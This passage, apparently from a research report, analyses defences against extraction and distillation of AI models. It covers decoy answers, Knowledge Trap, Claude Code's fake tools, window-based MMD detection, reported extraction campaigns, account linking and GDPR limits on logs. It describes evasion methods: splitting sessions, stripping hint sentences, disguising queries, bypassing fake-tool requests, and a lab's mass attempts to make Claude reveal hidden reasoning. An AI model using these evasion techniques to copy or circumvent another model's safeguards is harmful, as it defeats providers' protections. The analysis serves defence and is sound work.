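Wang and colleagues tested copies made with five extraction methods on four image collections, using 30,000 queries each. The patch produced the chosen class in 57% to 92% of cases, compared with at most 2% for copies of unprotected classifiers. They suggest treating a rate above about 10% as evidence of copying. The method barely weakens the copy. On one collection, a copy of the protected classifier scored 82.3% on ordinary images, compared with 83.0% for a copy of the unprotected one.

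The owner could also use the patch to sabotage the copy, which Wang and colleagues present as a deterrent. Sabotage would harm the copy's users, who may not know where the copy came from. In one test, once the patch was more than six pixels wide, it also began to fool the original classifier.

DAWN and HoneypotNet both rely on a fixed list of classes, so neither carries over directly to a model that writes text.

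### How Knowledge Trap wastes queries

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes Knowledge Trap, a method meant to waste the queries an extractor sends to a language model. It targets extraction software that uses each answer to choose the next question. The software picks out the terms in an answer and asks about those for which its copy of the model has the most uncertainty. If an answer about anaemia mentions ferritin, for example, the software might ask about ferritin next.

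The defender first builds a graph of facts that are true but useless to the copy, such as obsolete medical theories. For medicine, Dai and Dong had a language model suggest 4,230 topics. They removed those that overlapped with the vocabulary of the tests they would use, then trained a small model on 50 questions and answers about each remaining topic. They kept a topic only if this raised the small model's test score by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final graph has 1,500 topics, and the stored answer for each mentions three others. (About 3,300 topics reached the training test, and the whole construction took 2.8 hours. That is three seconds per topic, which is implausibly fast unless many processors ran in parallel.)

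While the service runs, the defender gives every query a suspicion score. If the score exceeds 0.6, the defender appends a hint to the model's normal answer. The hint is a sentence that mentions a topic from the graph, using one of 20 templates such as "This mechanism shares similarities with [topic]".

If the extractor's software queries that topic, it receives the stored answer, which mentions three more useless topics. The copy can answer few questions about them, so the software queries them next. No link leads out of the graph, so the extractor keeps sending queries about useless topics.

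Dai and Dong used GPT-4.1 as the original and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy. They measured agreement, the percentage of test questions on which the copy's answer matched the original's. These are the results after 500 queries:

| Test | Subject | Agreement without the trap | With the trap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 62.3% | 54.1% | 8.2 points |
| MedMCQA | Medicine | 50.2% | 42.8% | 7.4 points |
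| FinQA | Finance | 28.4% | 25.7% | 2.7 points |
| ConvFinQA | Finance | 37.8% | 31.2% | 6.6 points |
| CaseHOLD | Law | 41.5% | 35.3% | 6.2 points |
| Average | | 44.0% | 37.8% | 6.2 points |

The trap did better than the four other defences in the comparison, including PRADA, which looks for unusual queries. But these reductions are small for a method that sent about three quarters of the extractor's medical queries into the graph. One possible reason is that the Llama model could already answer many of the queries. Dai and Dong don't report how often it agreed with GPT-4.1 before the extraction, so we can't tell how much of the extractor's gain the trap prevented.

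The effect also depends heavily on how the extractor chooses questions. When the extractor used a list written in advance, the reduction on MedQA was 2.7 points. With questions that resembled the test's own, the reduction was 0.9 points with a standard deviation of 1.1, so there may have been no effect. This is a serious limitation because adversarial distillation can use prepared prompts that don't depend on earlier answers.

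Even an extractor who does follow the answers could remove the hint by cutting the last sentence of each answer, where it always appears. Dai and Dong tested a more elaborate filter, which looked for sentences similar to the hints, and found that it barely helped the extractor. They didn't report testing the simpler method.

### Checking the suspicion score by hand

With the settings that Dai and Dong used, the score for query number $t$ in a session is

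$$s_t=0.20+0.15\,L+0.15\,K+\min\left(0.35,\ 0.7\times\frac{t+1}{B}\right)$$

$L$ is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens and 0 otherwise. $K$ is 1 if the query contains a word such as "define", "explain" or "which". $B$ is the total number of queries the extractor plans to send.

Dai and Dong report that the score passes 0.6 at query 5. Suppose that query 5 is long and contains a keyword, which gives the highest possible score, and that the extractor's budget is 500:

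$$s_5=0.20+0.15+0.15+0.7\times\frac{6}{500}=0.508$$

This is well below 0.6, which the score would first exceed at $t=71$. Detection at query 5 would require a budget under 42 queries, but the smallest budget in the experiments was 100.

Other reported figures don't fit the formula either:

- The extractor's average score is given as 0.86, but the formula can't produce more than 0.85.
- With a threshold of 0.7, detection reportedly came at query 115, and with a threshold of 0.8 it came at query 58. Any score above 0.8 is also above 0.7, so the higher threshold can't lead to earlier detection in the same series of queries.
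- An extractor who used short queries without keywords was reportedly detected at query 14. The formula gives such queries at most 0.55, so it would never flag them.

The experiments may have used a different formula or different settings from those in the paper. If so, the reductions in agreement could still be real, but a provider who implemented the published formula shouldn't expect the same results.

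The formula requires a value for $B$, which the provider doesn't know and would have to guess. The guess would determine how soon the hints begin. A run of long keyword questions would trigger hints at $t=14$ if the provider assumed a budget of 100, and at $t=1{,}428$ if it assumed 10,000.

The count also restarts with each session. When the extractor disguised the queries, the reduction on MedQA fell from 8.2 points to 5.6. When the extractor also split the work over 20 sessions, it fell to 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.4. By the published formula, sessions of 25 queries would never trigger a hint if $B$ remained 500. Dai and Dong acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding up suspicion across an account's sessions, though an extractor could still evade this by opening new accounts.

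### The test on harmless users

Dai and Dong report no false alarms in two experiments, but neither could have produced one at the chosen threshold. The first used 8,242 harmless queries, which were questions from the five tests in the table, not messages from real customers. Under the formula, a single question at the start of a session can score only about 0.50, whatever it says. The second simulated 500 sessions of 50 questions each, and the highest possible score at the end of such a session is 0.57.

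Longer sessions could cause false alarms. One heavy user that Dai and Dong simulated is a student who asks 100 quick questions while preparing for an exam. They found no false alarms for this profile, and 95% of its scores were at or below 0.57. But if the hundredth question were long and contained a keyword, it would score 0.64. The score uses only length, a few common words and the number of queries, so it can't distinguish a student from an extractor who asks as many similar questions.

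The client's behavior after a hint could be better evidence. A provider could mention a different obscure topic to each account and see who asks about it. If a second account asks about a topic that the provider mentioned only to the first, the two accounts may belong to the same operation. This would use decoy answers to expose the querier, which Dai and Dong don't attempt. But the topics are real, so a curious reader or a history student might ask about them too. An invented topic, like Google's invented searches, would produce fewer coincidences, but the provider would be putting false information into its answers.

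### How much altered answers hinder copying

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested whether simpler changes to a language model's answers would make a copy worse. The original was Qwen3-14B, an open model that stood in for a commercial one, and each copy started from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang collected answers to 10,000 prompts, altered them in nine ways, and trained a separate copy on each set. The table shows five of the results. The last column gives the maths score of the altered answers, which honest customers would also receive.

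| Change to the answers | Copy's maths score | Copy's programming score | Customers' maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only alteration that made the copy much worse, and it did so only at maths. Each copy was also tested on general conversation, which gives 27 comparisons between a copy trained on altered answers and one trained on the originals. In 26 of them, the copy trained on altered answers scored between 93% and 103% of the other copy's score.

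Honest customers often lost more than the extractor. With wrong answers to 30% of prompts, the copy's maths score fell by about one point and the customers' by 18. The copy was then better at maths than the service it came from. (It had started from a capable model, and a real extractor could also check answers and discard the wrong ones.)

The one apparent success may be partly an artefact. In Jiang's procedure, the model writes its full solution, and the defence then removes everything except the final answer. This shouldn't make the final answers less correct, so customers' scores should hardly change. But they fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which suggests that the defence often deleted the answer too, or left it in a form that the grading program couldn't read. If so, the copy was trained on many damaged answers, and removing only the reasoning might protect the original model less than the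 table suggests.

Both models belong to the Qwen family, which Jiang notes may make copying easier. The altered answers might work better against an extractor who starts from an unrelated model.

Sending fewer useful answers is another option. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. This is the company's own estimate for several methods combined, and it measures the amount of data, not the quality of the resulting copies. Anthropic had earlier described campaigns of 16 million exchanges. A 99% cut would still leave 160,000, 16 times as many as Jiang used.

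Knowledge Trap looks small compared with those campaigns. Its graph can absorb roughly 1,500 queries, and the reduction in agreement shrank from 11.3 points at 1,000 queries to 8.1 at 2,000. Dai and Dong expect a larger graph to absorb proportionally more, but they haven't tested one at anything close to the campaigns' scale.

### Fictitious tools in Claude Code

At least one AI company appears to have built decoy material into a commercial product. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. An Anthropic spokesperson attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

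The blogger alex000kim (2026) found an anti-distillation setting called "fake_tools" in Claude Code's source code. When it is on, Claude Code has Anthropic's server add made-up tool definitions to the model's instructions. Tools are functions, such as opening a file, that the program can run for the model. The setting is apparently meant to contaminate the data of anyone who records Claude Code's traffic to train another model.

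The leaked code is good evidence that the setting existed. But the leak covered only the program on the user's computer, and the fictitious tools are added by the server. The code therefore doesn't show what the tool definitions contained, how many sessions received them, or whether they ever made a copied model worse.

The setting was also easy to avoid. alex000kim points out that an extractor could delete the request for fake tools before it reached the server, or use Claude through another company's service, where the program never sends the request.

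### What honest customers receive

DAWN doesn't distinguish extractors from other customers, so everyone receives wrong labels at the same rate. Szyller and colleagues consider this negligible because fewer than 0.5% of answers are wrong. That may be true for an app that sorts holiday photos, but in a medical service, a rate of 0.43% would mean about 430 deliberate errors in every 100,000 scans. A doctor who sent a scan again to check the label would get the same wrong answer, because the method has to be consistent to fool extractors.

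HoneypotNet should be less harmful, since it tries to preserve the correct label and mainly changes the probabilities. Dai and Dong report that it reduced accuracy on harmless queries by about 1.5%. This figure is hard to interpret because HoneypotNet replaces the last layer of an image classifier, while Dai and Dong were protecting GPT-4.1, a language model whose layers only OpenAI can change.

For Knowledge Trap, Dai and Dong report no loss of accuracy for harmless users. They argue that the graph contains only true facts and that legitimate users receive the model's normal answers. There are two problems with this:

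- Anyone who asks about a topic in the graph gets the stored answer, even if their suspicion score is low. A historian of medicine could therefore receive a series of prepared answers, each pointing to more obsolete theories. None of the 8,242 test questions was meant to represent such a user.
- A hint can be false even if every fact in the graph is true. The method picks the topic without checking whether it relates to the answer, but the template may claim that the two are similar. A medical student whom the score wrongly flagged could read that the mechanism of a modern drug resembles an ancient theory of bodily fluids.

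A provider could limit the harm by sending decoy answers only to suspected extractors, but if extractors are rare, most of the suspects will probably be harmless customers. A customer who is blocked will notice and can complain, whereas one who is quietly given altered answers may rely on them and never find out.

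## Detecting extraction in answered requests and linking accounts

An extractor has to send the real model many questions, so answered requests are the obvious place to look for extraction. Error logs and decoys are worth using only if they add to what a provider can already learn from the questions and the accounts that send them.

### From PRADA to whole windows of traffic

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues designed PRADA in 2019 to protect image classifiers. It measures the distance between each new image and the most similar one the same customer sent earlier. For an ordinary customer, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Extractors often sent slightly altered copies of earlier images, which distorted the curve. In the original tests, PRADA caught every extraction and raised no false alarms.

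The original method did much worse on text. When *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applied it to language model queries, the method flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of extractors. One likely reason is that an extractor can take ordinary sentences from a public source instead of making altered copies.

Liu, Guo and Dong, who wrote that study, compare whole windows of traffic. A window is a batch of queries, here 1,500, from one account or from many. A sentence encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The detector then measures how far the window is from a sample of past harmless traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For harmless queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and new queries $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it is

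$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The function $k$ gives the similarity of two queries, from nearly 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. The first term is the average similarity within the harmless sample, the second is the average within the window, and the third is twice the average between them. Hypothetical averages of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45 would give 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.20. If both sets came from the same traffic, the three averages would be about equal, so the result would be close to zero.

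The detector repeats this with 20 harmless samples and averages the results. To set the threshold, it compares 1,000 pairs of harmless samples and takes the 95th percentile, so it needs no examples of extraction.

### Results on fourteen pairs of query sets

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairs of query sets, one for extraction and one normal. The extraction queries were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts or text derived from Wikipedia. The normal ones included real chatbot conversations about medicine, film reviews and news. The researchers also mixed the two kinds, because an extractor might add harmless queries as cover or spread the work over many accounts.

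| Method | Harmless windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted to windows | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the queries lie from the centre of the harmless ones, caught more of the most diluted attacks than MMD did, but it also flagged about one harmless window in seven. With a looser threshold, MMD would probably catch more of these attacks and still raise fewer false alarms. On five of the pairs, moving MMD's threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% attack share from 74.4% to 83.6%, with 1.6% false alarms.

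A 95th-percentile threshold would normally give about 5% false alarms, but the rate was only 0.3%. This is most likely because each score used to set the threshold came from a single comparison, while a new window's score is an average of 20, which varies less and so exceeds the threshold less often. Averaging can't remove the variation that comes from the window itself, because all 20 comparisons involve the same window. If the samples are independent and the scores follow a bell curve, averaging reduces the standard deviation to about 54% of its original size. The threshold is then about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.6, and roughly one harmless window in 1,000 would exceed it. Consistent with this explanation, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% in tests with only one harmless sample per window.

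A service that received 15 million queries a day would fill 10,000 windows and, at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, wrongly flag about 30 of them. If few windows contain extraction, most alerts could be false, as in the earlier calculation for accounts.

The sharp fall in detection between a 10% and a 5% attack share follows from the mathematics. If a fraction $\rho$ of a window comes from an extractor, the average position of its queries moves a fraction $\rho$ of the way from harmless traffic towards extraction traffic. MMD² is a squared distance, so the signal is

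$$\rho^2 D$$

where $D$ is the value for pure extraction traffic. At a 10% share the signal is a hundredth of $D$, and at 5% it is a four-hundredth. The random noise shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the window, so halving the attack share requires a window about four times as large. To detect a 1% share as often as the test detected 5%, a provider would need windows of about 37,500 queries. Small windows are of little use for diluted attacks. With 100 queries instead of 1,500, detection at a 5% share fell from 74.4% to 1.2% on the same five pairs.

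### Unusual customers and contaminated samples

The false-alarm rate is probably much too optimistic for testing one customer at a time. In the experiments, the harmless windows were random samples from the same collection as the reference traffic, so the two were bound to look alike. A single customer's queries can look very different from the service's average traffic. The detector would probably flag a museum that translates 1,500 catalogue entries, for example. The provider could compare the museum's queries with its earlier ones, but this wouldn't work for a new account.

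Pooling many customers' traffic should average out such differences, but traffic also changes with exam seasons and new products. Liu, Guo and Dong therefore advise recalibrating the detector regularly.

The detector may also be responding to something other than extraction itself. Many of the pairs compare text derived from Wikipedia with film reviews or news, so a large distance may only show that the subjects differ. In another pair, both sides used questions from the same reading test, but the extraction queries had a fixed template around them, which an extractor could vary. None of the 14 pairs used prompts that ask a model to write out its reasoning, a kind of prompt that AI companies have reported in recent campaigns.

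In one test, the researchers chose extraction queries that resembled harmless ones. Detection fell from 84% to 70% at a 5% share, but stayed at 100% at shares of 10% or more. The disguise also made the queries less useful, lowering the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. The test covered only two methods on one task, so a better-funded extractor might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

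A provider also has to know that its reference traffic is harmless, which is difficult if extractors have been using the service for months. The researchers mixed extraction queries into the reference and repeated the test:

| Extraction queries in the reference | Harmless windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
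| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

These results look erratic, but the formula explains them. If the reference contains a fraction $c$ of extraction queries, the signal becomes

$$(\rho-c)^2D$$

so the detector responds only to the difference between the two shares, in either direction. A difference of five points led to a flag in 57% to 63% of cases, and a difference of ten points in 90% to 94%. When the shares were equal, the detector flagged almost nothing. An extraction that has always been part of the traffic is therefore invisible to this test, and if it stops, the clean traffic that follows will look suspicious.

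### Signals in the reported campaigns

AI companies have described several real extraction campaigns, and their reports give some idea of which evidence worked. But these companies are the accusers and have a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't check most of the attributions.

Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges it disclosed in February 2026 to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Those it attributed to Moonshot were of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation, but details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also used network addresses, other technical traces and, in some cases, reports from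 partners who had seen the same behaviour. It noticed many similar prompts aimed at a few valuable abilities. It didn't list failed requests or decoys as evidence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese labs. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic looks for irregular activity and uses metadata to find accounts that belong to proxy services, then tries to trace them to an organisation so it can act against them all together. It also runs classifiers designed to recognise extraction prompts. Again, it names neither errors nor decoys as a signal, although "irregular activity" could cover both.

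One episode in Anthropic's September account fits the hypothesis that failures cluster while an extractor is testing. A lab sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. Anthropic doesn't explain how the requests were rejected. If the rejections were ordinary refusals, a log of API errors would have missed most of them, but a provider that counted refusals could have noticed the test before the larger campaign began.

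OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller campaign, also aimed at hidden reasoning, that OpenAI found in July 2026. According to The Tribune, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests with a telltale pattern from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. A search for related prompts then led to a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the operators belonged together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the attempts succeeded. Neither news report mentions errors or decoys.

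OpenAI has since closed one route to the hidden reasoning. If its API now rejects requests that try this route, the attempts will appear in its error logs. Harmless software should rarely cause this error, so it could be better evidence of extraction than most failures providers record today. The provider would first have to discover the route, as OpenAI did from answered requests and reports by outside researchers.

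In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* listed the company's defences as adversarial testing, model training, classifiers, protections in the API and investigations of coordinated campaigns, with no mention of error logs or decoys. In OpenAI's own tests, the new safeguards cut the success rate of one kind of attack on hidden reasoning from 54.0% to 0.2%. This result measures prevention and doesn't show how many extractors OpenAI detects. The company had been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

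In September, the US government made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Anthropic has accused all of these companies except StepFun, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists signs of extraction that include fraudulent accounts, single accounts used from many addresses, and requests sent through intermediaries that remove identifying details. When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched to another automatically.

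That last habit could produce the same pairs of requests as software that switches accounts when a quota runs out. The Next Web's summary doesn't suggest looking for these pairs or mention decoy endpoints. According to the summary, the agencies do recommend a form of decoy answer, in which providers subtly alter their replies to suspected extractors without telling them.

None of the six companies in the advisory responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware, but OpenAI had not yet published its findings.

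### Extraction with other people's questions

Some of the campaigns would be hard to detect from the content of their queries. Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of something similar, and Xiaomi of replaying its users' saved conversations through Claude.

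If that is right, many of the questions came from ordinary people with ordinary tasks, so their distance from harmless traffic might be small. The extraction would be visible mainly in the accounts, because one customer would appear to be hundreds of people working on unrelated problems in a dozen languages. (An honest company that offers a chatbot to the public would look like this too.)

SenseTime's alleged method would be even harder to detect. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of conversations from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. The people who asked the questions may not have known that anyone was copying a model. No query test, error log or decoy could identify the buyer.

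### How many accounts it takes to fill a window

An account-by-account test needs accounts that send enough queries. The averages in the reported campaigns vary widely:

| Activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each | Accounts needed for 1,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, February disclosure | 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | 3 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 | 2 |
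| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | 27 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI), one operation over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 | 1 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | 6 |
| OpenAI's case, two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 | 375 |

The Zhipu operation is the only one in which the average account would have filled a window of 1,500 by itself within the period shown. At its peak rate, the average Alibaba account would have filled one in about two days. In the other cases, the provider would have to pool accounts. These figures are averages, and a few accounts in each campaign may have sent far more than the rest.

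The provider can't pool queries from all accounts. If a service handled 100 million requests in the two days in which OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious ones, the attack share would be 0.016%, and only about one in every four or five random windows of 1,500 queries would contain an extraction query. The MMD test can't detect so small a share. To use the test, the provider has to find accounts that probably belong together and pool their queries.

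### Linking from a single clue

Account linking means inferring from shared addresses, payments, timing or prompts that several accounts belong to one operation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts the evidence into four groups: what a client asks, who appears to be asking, where the requests come from, and how the client behaves over time. Failed requests and contacts with decoy endpoints could belong to any of the last three.

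OpenAI started with a pattern in the prompts and went from 4,000 users to 15,000. A decoy could provide a similar starting point. Suppose a provider plants a fake model name in an old configuration file, and a paying customer's account requests that model. That request alone may be innocent, but suppose the provider also finds three other accounts with the same payment card. If all four accounts sent their first requests within the same ten minutes and then worked through similar lists of prompts, the case would be much stronger. Their combined queries might also be enough for an MMD test, even if no single account had enough.

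A shared error could start the same process. If several new accounts send the same impossible setting, they may be running the same software. The evidence is only as good as the error is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 harmless accounts makes this mistake in a given week. On a service with a million harmless accounts, the provider should expect

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=100$$

innocent matches. If it also requires the accounts to have been opened in the same hour as the suspect's, and this is true of one harmless account in 1,000, the expected number falls to 0.1. But this multiplication assumes that the two clues are independent. Students on a programming course may all open accounts in the same hour and copy the same faulty line from a handout.

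A decoy outside the service usually gives investigators only an IP address to start from. Matching that address to a customer account is useful if one person has used the address for months, but nearly useless if the address belongs to a commercial proxy.

Someone running a large extraction may also use several providers of the same model. CNAS notes that a person can query GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each of which sees only its own part of the traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic both share technical indicators with other companies, but privacy commitments and the law limit how much they can pool. A record of contact with a decoy endpoint might be easier to share than a customer's prompts, since it need not contain any of the customer's work.

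### How a wrong link spreads

Linking becomes dangerous when a provider uses each linked account as a starting point for further links. If account A shares an address with B, and B shares a card with C, an automatic rule may group all three although A and C have nothing in common. Even if each link independently had a 90% chance of being right, all the links in a chain of seven would be right only 48% of the time.

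One mistake can also bring in many accounts. Let $r$ be the average number of further harmless accounts that each wrongly linked account adds. The expected number of harmless accounts that result from one mistake is

$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. With $r=0.5$ it is 2, and with $r=0.9$ it is 10. If $r$ is 1.5, six further rounds produce about 32 wrongly linked accounts on average, and the group continues to grow until the provider stops the process or runs out of accounts. A shared office address or the proxy of a large university could push $r$ well above 1.

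Accounts that share a proxy may not belong to the same extraction campaign. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The shared proxy shows that the three companies had a common supplier, but it would be wrong to conclude that they were running one campaign. Another account shared proxies with a group of banned accounts but belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

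Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. If a request made with a stolen key reaches a decoy, the provider may correctly attribute the request to an extractor but wrongly suspect the account's owner. Linking the owner's other accounts would then extend that suspicion to the whole company, so the provider should contact the owner and replace the key before closing any accounts.

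A provider can reduce the damage by linking only through rare features, limiting how many steps it follows from the first clue, and requiring some evidence from each account's own activity. The MMD test alone isn't enough for this last check. It detected 93.7% of windows in which nine out of ten queries were harmless, so it can flag a badly assembled group, but the alarm doesn't show which accounts sent the remaining queries. Closing every account in the group might therefore shut out mostly innocent customers.

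## What privacy law allows in error and decoy logs

Searching for extractors produces records about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a provider can keep about them, for what purpose and for how long. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It does not protect companies themselves, but a company's API account usually has an employee's name on it. The United States has no general federal equivalent, and the relevant American statutes mostly concern who may read a communication or disclose its contents.

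### Personal data and secrets in failed requests

Even a short entry in an error-traffic log contains a network address and a time. If the request included a known API key, the provider can link the entry to an account, and through it to a name, an email address and a payment card. A log that keeps the whole request also contains the prompt, which could be a letter about a divorce that mentions people who have never heard of the provider.

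Failed requests are probably more likely than successful ones to contain misplaced secrets, because the misplacement often causes the failure. For example, a developer pastes a password into the field for the model's name and gets a 404. A program sends one company's API key to another company's service, which returns a 401 and may store a key that still works elsewhere. A coding assistant sends a whole project folder, including a database password, and the service rejects the request as too long.

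Storing secrets like these can be expensive. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €91 million for storing some users' passwords on its internal systems without encryption. Meta had done this by mistake and reported it in March 2019. Employees could read between 200 and 600 million passwords, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta fined €91m by DPC for improperly storing passwords* (2024). Outsiders could not access the passwords, but the regulator still treated their storage as a personal data breach. It found that Meta had not protected the passwords, documented the breaches or notified the regulator as the GDPR requires.

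The decision is not a direct precedent for error logs, because the regulator's announcement mentions only "internal systems". But the regulator stressed that the passwords were sensitive because they would give access to users' accounts, as a working API key does. A provider that finds readable keys in its error log should therefore consider whether it has to report a breach. The GDPR normally allows 72 hours to report one, and breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk need not be reported.

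### When an address identifies someone

The leading judgment on IP addresses concerns a log much like an error log. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites that logged each visitor's IP address, the page requested, the time and whether the request had succeeded. The government kept these logs to prevent attacks and prosecute attackers. The addresses were dynamic, meaning they changed from time to time, and only the visitor's internet provider knew who had used which one.

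In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the information needed to identify the visitor, if it could reasonably be expected to use them. Germany appeared to offer such means, since an operator could go to the authorities after a cyberattack. The address would not be personal data if identification were illegal or took disproportionate effort. A provider that keeps an error log to pursue extractors will struggle to argue that it would never use such legal means. Many addresses in the log belong to rented servers and identify nobody, but the provider usually can't tell which, so it is safer to treat them all as personal data.

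A later case, *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), concerned pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifiers so that records can be tied to a person only with separately kept information. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The EU's General Court considered the matter from Deloitte's perspective and found that Deloitte had no realistic or lawful way to identify the people who wrote the comments. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* traces this reasoning to *Breyer*.

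The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. It agreed that pseudonymised data need not be personal data for every recipient. But the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their comments had to be judged from the agency's position when it collected them, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains. The Court also held that the comments related to their authors because they contained personal opinions, as many prompts do. The case fell under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way as the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

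If a model provider replaces account names with codes and sends its error log to a security company, the log is still personal data for the provider, which can reverse the codes. It may not be personal data for the security company. Even so, the provider must have told its customers, when it collected their data, that this kind of recipient might receive it. The same applies to the technical indicators that AI companies share with each other about suspected extractors, if those indicators describe identifiable people.

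### Legitimate interests and purpose limitation

The GDPR requires one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Consent does not work for detection because extractors would refuse it. Providers usually rely on legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). This ground applies if the provider needs the data to pursue a legitimate interest and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

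Recital 49, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, recognises processing personal data for network and information security as a legitimate interest, provided that the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping attacks that overload a service. Trying stolen API keys is clearly an attempt at unauthorised access.

Recital 49 is harder to apply to an extractor with a paid account. On a narrow reading, this person breaks a contract but does not threaten security, since the service keeps running and no stored data leaks. On a wider reading, opening accounts under false names after a ban is unauthorised access, so the recital applies. The provider may not need the recital. In *KNLTB* (C-621/22, 2024), a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' data, the Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial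 interest can be legitimate. But a court will probably give a commercial interest less weight than security when balancing it against customers' privacy.

Purpose limitation bars a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. Most error logs exist so that engineers can find faults. Searching the same log for stolen keys is closely related, but it can lead to a customer's account being closed. A provider can avoid a dispute over whether the two purposes are compatible by declaring both from the start. It would have a much weaker case for using the stored prompts to train its next model. The French regulator, the CNIL, treats using security logs to count employees' working hours as misuse.

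When a business customer sends its own clients' data through an API, the provider usually acts as a processor, handling the data on the customer's instructions. If the provider also searches those requests for signs of model extraction for its own benefit, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis.

### How much to keep, for how long, and whom to tell

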